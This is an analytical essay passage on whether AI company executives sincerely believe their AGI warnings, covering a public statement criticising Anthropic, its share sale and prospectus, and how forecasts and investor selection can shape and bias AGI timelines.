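In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* publicly accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised, says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. People who disagree on much else also signed it, including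 Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting it to go faster. Several signatories have companies of their own, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs River AI.

Nobody disputes that Anthropic warns about powerful AI while racing to build it. Its familiar justification is that somebody will build it anyway, and it is better for a careful American company to do so than a careless or authoritarian rival. Someone could argue this sincerely or because it is profitable. Stronger evidence is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which the organisers cite, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The decision suggests that Anthropic was less willing to make sacrifices for safety on its own than it had once said.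 It doesn't show that the company had stopped believing its warnings, since people often fail to make sacrifices for things they believe in.

The signatories timed their statement for the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The sale still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Anthropic had also warned investors in its own prospectus, which has over 90 pages on risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and concedes that the company's models may improve faster than its safety measures. The sale suggests that these warnings cost Anthropic little, and lawyers would have advised including them anyway, so they are weak evidence that the company is honest even when it loses money by it.

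Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). That he gave up his job is good evidence that at least one person inside the company believed in the danger, but the executives who stayed may see things differently.

### How a forecast can change what it predicts

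A forecast of AGI can bring AGI closer by attracting money and talented people. Sarma and colleagues warn officials not to treat such forecasts as neutral observations.

Their example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American chip industry then used it as the baseline for its plans. Companies knew they would fall behind if they failed to keep up with the curve, so they spent what was necessary. Moore himself said it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

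The same thing could happen with AGI if money is the main obstacle. Suppose AGI requires $1 trillion of research and computing. If everyone expects it in 20 years, investors might spend $50 billion a year, and it would take 20 years. If executives persuade them that it is five years away, they might spend $200 billion a year, and it would take five. Either forecast would come true because people believed it, so an executive who was right about five years would not have known more than a forecaster who was right about 20.

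The effect has limits. Extra money won't produce AGI on schedule if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, and Japan's Fifth Generation project failed despite its funding. A forecast can also defeat itself. If officials believe that AGI is two years away and respond with a strict pause, AGI will arrive late, and the executive's prediction will look like a sales pitch. Sarma and colleagues note that pessimistic forecasts have effects too, since they can reduce investment or leave governments complacent.

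This gives executives another reason to announce early dates, one they could admit openly. Chip companies coordinated their investments around a shared timetable, and AI companies can do the same. Governments can also use such a timetable to plan safety research. But when an executive's date depends partly on whether the government provides the power stations, it is closer to a proposal than a prediction. An official should ask what the date would be without the power stations.

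### Believing what pays

People can easily promote AGI out of both self-interest and sincere belief, as Ben Goertzel did in the 2000s. *AGI Hype* accuses the industry of using AGI as a distraction, but concedes that nobody can produce evidence of executives' intentions and that some executives may be honestly worried.

The AGI dates officials hear can be biased even when every executive is honest, because investors choose whom to fund. Suppose 100 people want to start AI companies, and their honest estimates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2069. Investors back the ten who expect it soonest. Those ten become chief executives and testify before Congress, where they give dates between 2030 and 2033. Officials never hear from the other ninety, so they don't learn that the average estimate for the whole group is about 2050.

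Success can then strengthen the belief. A chief executive who has borrowed money on the expectation that AGI will arrive by 2030 would find it painful to conclude that it will take until 2050, and most of the people he talks to at work have reasons to agree with him. He would face these pressures even if 2030 were the right date.

The two motives are easier to tell apart when they would lead a company to act differently. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, slowing down could cost its shareholders a lot of money, and Mills expects that pressure to conflict with its safety commitments. If the company stops a profitable model before anything has gone wrong or a law or rival forces it to, that will be better evidence of what its executives believe than any date they have given officials so far.
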